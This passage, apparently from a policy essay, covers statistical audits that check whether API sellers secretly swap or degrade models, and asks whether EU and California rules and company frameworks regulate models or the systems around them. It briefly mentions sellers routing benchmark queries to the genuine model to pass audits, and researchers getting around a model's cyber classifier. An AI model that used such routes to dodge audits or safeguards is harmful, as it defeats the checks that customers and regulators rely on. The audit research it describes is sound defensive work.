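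$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

trials. With $p_1 = 0.880$ and $p_2 = 0.843$, this gives about 1,360 trials per system, or 2,720 in total. Anthropic's 445 trials per configuration would detect a gap of this size only about 36% of the time. Running both systems on the same tasks can reduce the number somewhat, because some tasks are easy or hard for both.

If the seller swaps models on only some requests, the gap shrinks and the test becomes much more expensive:

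| Share of requests that go to the weaker system | Gap in success rate | Trials needed per system |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.7 points | 1,360 |
| 50% | 1.85 points | 5,200 |
| 20% | 0.74 points | 31,000 |
| 10% | 0.37 points | 123,000 |

Few customers could pay for 123,000 long coding tasks, and even then a seller could pass the test by recognising the benchmark and sending its questions to the genuine model. A cheaper substitute also may not score lower. In Cai and colleagues' tests, a quantized Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters scored 33.2% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 29.6% for the original.

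### Comparing the text itself

Marking an answer right or wrong throws away most of the information in it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the wording instead. Their tester sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then asks whether the two sets of replies could have come from the same source. The test uses a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

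$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are replies from the trusted copy, $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the API, and $k$ counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two replies from the same source match at 12 positions on average, for either source, but replies from different sources match at only 9. The discrepancy is $12 + 12 - 18 = 6$. If the sources were identical, all three averages would be about 12 and the discrepancy would be about zero. The tester can judge whether 6 is more than chance would produce by shuffling the replies between the two groups many times and recalculating the discrepancy each time.

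With 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantized and watermarked models (watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text). Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which companies offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. It flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Replies from some endpoints differed more from those of Meta's published weights than a different model's replies would have.

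A flag shows that something differs without showing why. The provider may have quantized the model, made a mistake in its sampling code or served another model, and only the last is what most people mean by substitution. (Liang disclosed being a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, and said the company didn't see the work before publication.)

The test also works poorly when only some replies come from the substitute. Cai and colleagues mixed replies from an original Llama model and its quantized version. When 20% of the replies came from the quantized version, the test did no better than chance. With smaller models, the test detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every reply came from the quantized version.

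A newer method does much better with mixtures. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, starts from the fact that honest providers also run the same model differently. They choose their own temperature (how random the wording is), penalties for repetition and default system prompts. Such choices tend to shift all the replies together, whereas an occasional substitute adds a few that look strange one by one. The method gives each reply a score:

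$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

For each token $t$, $s_t$ measures how improbable that token is under the claimed model, $H_t$ is the average expected at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the expected variance. The tester first finds the temperature at which the whole batch's scores center on zero, which removes most of the legitimate variation. The tester then counts the replies that still score above 3 and compares that count with the counts from legitimate set-ups.

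With 200 requests, about 20 of them sent to a substitute model, API-TAIL had at least a 69% chance of detecting the swap in 13 of 16 settings. In API-TAIL's main comparisons, older tests, including Gao and colleagues' method, had no power to detect substitution at that rate. API-TAIL raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on any of 26 ordinary honest endpoints. But it almost never detected the swap when the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from the developer's own platform with default settings. Even when that model wrote a quarter of the replies, the chance of detection was 7%. This gap matters because an older version of the same model is an obvious substitute.

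Both methods work best with models whose weights anyone can download. Nobody outside Anthropic can run a trusted copy of Fable 5. A tester who compared today's replies with last month's might detect a change, but couldn't tell which version Anthropic had described.

These tests are also meant to detect a different model, so some are designed to ignore changed settings. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an 80-request audit flagged a complete change of model 78% of the time and a small temperature change in the same model 8% of the time. That is sensible for catching fraud, but a pass can't rule out a new system prompt or a lower reasoning effort.

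Hidden safeguards are harder still to catch because they apply to so few requests. If 0.03% of traffic triggers one, a tester who sends 1,000 ordinary requests has only a 26% chance of getting even one weakened reply. The tester would have to guess in advance which subject triggers the safeguard and send many requests about it.

### Resellers and the missing reasoning

Zhang, Zhang and Liu's method, SWAP, checks reasoning effort without a trusted copy of the model. It sends the same problem to a relay twice, in random order, once at the effort the customer pays for and once at a lower effort. If the relay secretly treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be better. The relay must therefore be treating them differently if the higher-effort requests consistently get better answers.

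The method measures evidence by betting. The tester starts with one unit and bets a fixed fraction of the total on the paid answer each time. With a stake of 60%, each win multiplies the total by 1.6, each loss multiplies it by 0.4, and ties leave it unchanged. Seven wins in a row turn 1 into about 27. If the relay is cheating, the bet is fair, so the total has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the tester continues. SWAP spreads the bet over many stakes because nobody knows the best one beforehand.

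SWAP certified 20 of 27 models, in some cases with only 14 requests. When the researchers audited seven commercial relays, six failed on at least one model. Some relays gave customers less reasoning than they paid for, and others gave more than customers asked for, which makes money for a relay that charges a markup on every token.

A certificate doesn't prove that the customer got the full amount of effort. A relay that turned "max" into "high" could still beat a comparison request at "low". Failing the test is also weaker evidence of cheating when a model's answers hardly improve with extra effort.

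Resellers also mislead researchers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service isn't available. They found that 187 academic papers had used these services, 116 of which had passed peer review. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 failed a check for the claimed model's characteristic responses. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's API but only about 37% through the shadow APIs.

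The researchers warn that a match with another model is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it, and they don't claim the result holds for the other 14 services. Still, a paper that reports how "GPT-5" behaves may describe a different model if its authors used one of these services. A safety result could be wrong in either direction, since some shadow endpoints gave less harmful answers than the official model and others scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness.

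### What a provider could prove

Providers could make checking much easier, for example by publishing *log probabilities*, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. Cai and colleagues judged these the strongest software evidence because even small differences in the weights change them. But they also vary a little with hardware and software, and the tester needs a copy of the model for comparison. In March 2025, OpenAI's API could return them for the top 20 candidates for each token, while Anthropic's returned none.

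Another way is to run the model in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a chip that can prove which code and weights it is running. In Cai and colleagues' test with a small Llama model, this reduced total output by less than 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once, though the first word took 16% longer to appear. The slowdown looks acceptable, but providers have to choose to offer such proof. To cover a whole product, the proof would also have to include the system prompt, the router and the classifiers. A proof for the model alone would not have revealed any of the three faults in Claude Code.

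### Comparing an app with its own weights

When a company offers a chat app and also publishes the model's weights, outsiders can separate what the service adds from what the model learned in training. The Chinese company DeepSeek did both with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. People who asked the app about subjects that China censors, such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, sometimes saw an answer begin to appear before a standard refusal replaced it. A filter in DeepSeek's service removed the text. That filter isn't part of the weights, so a copy of R1 run elsewhere doesn't have it. But the copy still avoids some of these subjects or repeats the Chinese government's position, which shows that part of the censorship comes from training.

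A tester can estimate how many refusals come from training and how many from the service by putting the same questions to the app and the downloaded model. In an invented example, the app refuses 80 of 100 sensitive questions and the downloaded model refuses 50, with 48 refused by both. The 48 shared refusals probably come from training. The 32 that only the app refused probably come from the service, and the 2 that only the downloaded model refused may be chance. Because answers vary, the tester should ask each question several times. Slanted answers are worth counting separately, since censorship can shape an answer without causing a refusal.

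The comparison is valid only if both sides use the same version of the model. Many people who ran "R1" on a laptop were using one of DeepSeek's smaller *distilled* models, which are Qwen or Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. A copy hosted by another company may have its own filters, and DeepSeek's app may have a system prompt that the downloaded model lacks.

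## Do laws and company safety frameworks judge the model or the system?

The European Union's AI Act regulates both models and systems, with separate duties for each. A *general-purpose AI model* can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. According to the Act's recitals, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an *AI system*, which is what people use. The weights behind Claude Fable 5 are therefore a model, and the Claude app, which combines them with classifiers and a system prompt, is a system.

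### Who owes which duties in Europe

As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and can generate language, or images or video from text. Above $10^{25}$ operations, the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk*, a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market.

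A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, even if training it took $10^{24}$ operations, because its range of tasks is too narrow. By the same reasoning, a router or a safety classifier normally isn't a general-purpose model. The law covers them as components of a system or as safeguards for another model.

A provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

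Suppose a software firm sells the shop owner a customer-service bot that runs on Fable 5. Anthropic Ireland, which Anthropic names as the provider of its models in Europe, must meet the legal duties for the model. The software firm provides the system, so it must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. The firm doesn't take on Anthropic's duties by adding a system prompt or a filter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

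OpenAI provides both the model and the system for ChatGPT, as Anthropic does for the Claude app. This summer's amendment to the Act clarifies that the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises such systems. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* lists exceptions, including uses in policing, border control, courts and finance. A single regulator can therefore examine the weights and the router of an ordinary chat assistant together.

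The Commission also counts models differently from the way companies name them. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* quotes it as saying that a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run". Anything the same provider does to the model afterwards is part of that lifecycle and "never a new model", as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) puts it. By this rule, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model, and it would still be the same model if Anthropic trained those weights further and sold the result under a new name. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

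### What applies in December 2026

The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the "Digital Omnibus", entered into force on July 27, 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against reading it as a broad pause. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but most of the duties that matter for chat assistants already apply:

| Rule | Applies from | Unit |
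|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | August 2, 2025 | Model |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Model |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | August 2, 2026 | System |
| Two new prohibitions | December 2, 2026 | System |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 | System |
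| High-risk uses, such as employment and education | December 2, 2027 | System |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | System |

*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives the two dates for models. The best short guides to the changes to the system rules are *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

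The shop owner's chat about server logs isn't a high-risk use. A tool that uses the same model to sort job applicants could be, but its provider now has another year to comply with the rules for high-risk uses.

The marking rule requires providers to label generated content in a form that software can detect. The label shows that an AI produced the text but doesn't have to identify the model. Nothing in the table requires ChatGPT or Claude to tell an ordinary user which model answered.

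### Safeguards in the Code of Practice

The Act states the duties for systemic risk in general terms. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns them into procedures. Signing the Code is voluntary, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. Signing helps a company demonstrate compliance with the Act, but isn't conclusive evidence of it.

The Code's safety chapter applies to models and "not AI systems", but the same paragraph recognises that a risk assessment should include the system architecture, the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, because these can change how well the safeguards work. A company therefore can't properly assess Fable 5's biology risk without considering its classifiers.

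Before releasing a model, a signatory must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again. After release, it runs lighter evaluations at points it chose in advance. These points can be tied to changes in user access, in the computing power used to run the model, or in what the model can do in its environment.

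Two further duties cover later changes, even if the model's weights stay the same. The company must review its safety framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to believe that its safeguards have become, or will become, "materially less effective". It must also repeat the full assessment of a model if something materially undermines its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

### California's SB 53

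California's law has applied since January 2026 and mainly requires developers to publish information. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes operations used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer.

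SB 53's wording is less tidy than the EU's, because it defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system". A lawyer could argue that ChatGPT, with its router, fits that phrase. But the law's threshold measures training, and it describes weights as parameters "in a frontier model", so "model" more naturally refers to the trained network. The law firm Latham & Watkins reads it much the same way in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, which says SB 53 focuses primarily on the development of frontier models.

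A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report, which can be a system card, gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

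The law's item on restrictions comes closest to requiring a description of a configuration. The law doesn't mention fallback models, routers or classifier thresholds, and it doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to explain in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, so the companies largely set that threshold themselves.

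### How the companies combine the two units

The research organisation GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that voluntary company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU rules. The usual method is to rate what a model could do and then judge whether the safeguards are good enough for that rating. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template drawn mainly from the EU Code, uses the same method.

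For biological thresholds, Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers both the product and the model weights. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that people won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". A separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers legal requirements such as SB 53.

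These are the ratings that Anthropic gave Mythos 5 in June 2026 and OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra in September:

| Label | What a model at this level can do | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use known types of chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having this ability |
| CB-2 (Anthropic) | Replace the scarce expertise needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Mythos 5 falls short |
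| Cyber Tier 1 (Anthropic) | Help meaningfully with attacks that use known techniques, though large operations still need people | Mythos 5 is in this tier |
| Cyber Tier 2 (Anthropic) | Run whole operations alone, invent new attacks and adapt to keep its access | Mythos 5 falls short |
| Critical for cybersecurity (OpenAI) | Find unknown flaws and new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without step-by-step guidance | GPT-6 Astra has reached it |

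Anthropic called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. In the exercise on protecting crops, pairs of people using Mythos 5 did in 16 hours what graders estimated would otherwise take 40 to 95 working days. But in a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan biological attacks, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic concluded that the model was too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors to replace most world-class experts.

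Anthropic also revised the CB-2 threshold on May 26, two weeks before the release, "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). That may be a good reason, but a company that changes a threshold shortly before deciding whether its new product has crossed it needs a lot of trust from outsiders. The label made less practical difference than it might have, because Anthropic restricted Fable 5's frontier biology anyway. It also restricted hacking, although Mythos 5 was only in the lower cyber tier.

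The companies' labels can't be compared with each other because the two companies drew their lines in different places. Astra, rated "Critical", may well be a stronger hacker than Mythos 5, rated "Tier 1", but that can't be inferred from the labels. Mythos 5 is in the lower of two tiers, yet in a test on Chrome's JavaScript engine it managed to run code of its choice through more than half of the 41 known flaws.

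OpenAI's rating of Astra also affected its internal work. OpenAI says it isolated that work more strictly and encrypted saved copies of the weights, besides strengthening protections against harmful use. The Preparedness Framework, as published in April 2025, requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, but only before deployment for one at the High level below it. A model can therefore need safeguards before it is part of any product.

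### Three changes that leave the weights alone

Much of what changes in a chat assistant happens outside the weights, so the rules have to be tested on those changes too.

Anthropic loosened a classifier in August 2026, when it opened most everyday biology to Fable 5 users. In the EU, the change doesn't create a new model, and the AI Act has no specific rule about classifier thresholds. Under the Code of Practice, Anthropic would have to review its framework if the safeguards became materially less effective, and reassess the model if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer held. Since Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, it could reasonably conclude that it didn't have to do either. The company makes that judgment first, though the AI Office can now demand information and check.

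SB 53 does not mention classifiers. If a "modified version" of a model means one with modified weights, a developer that changes only a classifier owes no new report. Two other provisions could still matter. A large developer that materially changes its published framework must post the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers also may not make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that turned off a classifier but kept advertising it might therefore break the law, even if turning it off required no notice.

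Anthropic's own policy includes a more direct promise to keep to the safeguards described in its Risk Reports or report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. These reports appear every three to six months, so the public might not get a formal account of a loosened classifier until six months after the change.

Anthropic must produce a faster analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Read literally, this rule wouldn't apply even if the company offered Mythos 5 to everybody without classifiers, because the weights would be no more capable than before. Other parts of the policy would forbid such a release. For a CB-1 model, Anthropic says it will keep classifiers at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers, and it promises to make a strong attempt to prevent lasting changes from significantly raising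 the risk. But neither commitment requires it to tell anyone promptly about such changes.

OpenAI's 2025 safety framework covers a significant change in how the company deploys an existing model, if the change means an earlier report on capabilities or safeguards no longer applies. OpenAI decides whether a change is that significant.

None of these texts contains a rule specifically about fallbacks. If a provider switches to a new fallback that is a frontier model, that model will have its own assessment and transparency report, but no text expressly requires an assessment of the main model and the fallback together. The Code's general duties would apply only if the change materially weakened the safeguards or the case for accepting the risk.

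Changing only the fallback model could easily change the result of a safety assessment. Anthropic concluded in June that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 takes over the tasks that Fable 5's classifiers flag. If a model better at hacking replaced Opus 4.8, that conclusion would no longer follow, even with Fable 5's weights and classifiers unchanged. Anthropic has kept Opus 4.8 for those requests.

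Anthropic has moved the fallback for flagged biology requests from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. The system card says these requests go to "the latest Claude Opus model", which covers a more capable substitute without any edit. The only clear route to public notice is Anthropic's next Risk Report, where its policy would require it to mention the change if it considered the change noteworthy.

When OpenAI stopped automatically switching ChatGPT users to a reasoning model, it changed which model answered millions of questions. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules for models required a new assessment for that change alone. A signatory of the EU's Code of Practice could have chosen such a change as a trigger for a lighter evaluation, since it affects how much computing power each user gets, but the Code doesn't require that choice.

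This omission is partly justified, because sending more people to a weaker model probably reduces the danger of a catastrophic attack. But the weaker model may be worse in other ways. GPT-5's fast model, for example, was worse at resisting jailbreaks about non-violent crime. More unsafe answers of that kind wouldn't normally amount to a catastrophic risk under SB 53, which counts only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage.

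The same gap applies to the safety router for people in distress. If OpenAI withdrew it, individual users could be seriously harmed, but frameworks written for weapons, large-scale hacking and loss of control would barely apply. Other laws might apply, such as those on product liability. The Commission's guidelines expressly do not cover liability.

### Should the law regulate models or systems?

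In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) argues that governments should require model developers to test for catastrophic risks, undergo outside evaluation and make continuing disclosures if they train models with more than $10^{25}$ operations and meet a revenue or spending test. California's legislature took a similar view in SB 53, which the State Assembly's analysis describes as a light-touch law for developers of "the most powerful and expensive models".

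There are good practical reasons for this. A few companies train such models and thousands build on them, so one competent test for dangerous biological capabilities means downstream firms don't have to attempt their own, which most couldn't do. Duties on the developer also cover internal use and protecting the weights from theft, where product safeguards don't help. Anthropic has an interest in rules that resemble its own practice, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

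Training compute is easy to count, but the Commission itself calls it "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It also does not measure safeguards, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are identical by this measure.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety is not a model property, which supports regulating systems and their uses. The EU's high-risk rules do this, since they apply to systems used for hiring or credit scoring, whichever model is inside. So does Colorado's law on high-risk systems, which Latham & Watkins contrast with SB 53. The self-harm results for Fable 5 strongly support this approach, because a rule based only on the model's weights would not account for what the Claude app's system prompt achieved.

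But systems change constantly, and a full reassessment for every change would also cause harm. When researchers found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic needed to retrain a classifier quickly. If a law had made it wait for approval, attackers would have had more time to use the same workaround.

The law should probably keep applying its tests for catastrophic abilities to the model, and add a simple requirement that providers disclose changes to the system. A provider would publish a dated entry whenever it materially loosened a safeguard, replaced a fallback model or changed which model answers by default. It would reassess the risk only where an earlier safety conclusion depended on the old arrangement. Anthropic already wants the law to require updated system cards when developers substantially modify their models, and this would extend the idea to the rest of the system.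 The disclosures needn't be a heavy burden, since the system card's changelog entry for Anthropic's replacement of Fable 5's hidden safeguard in June took up less than half a page.
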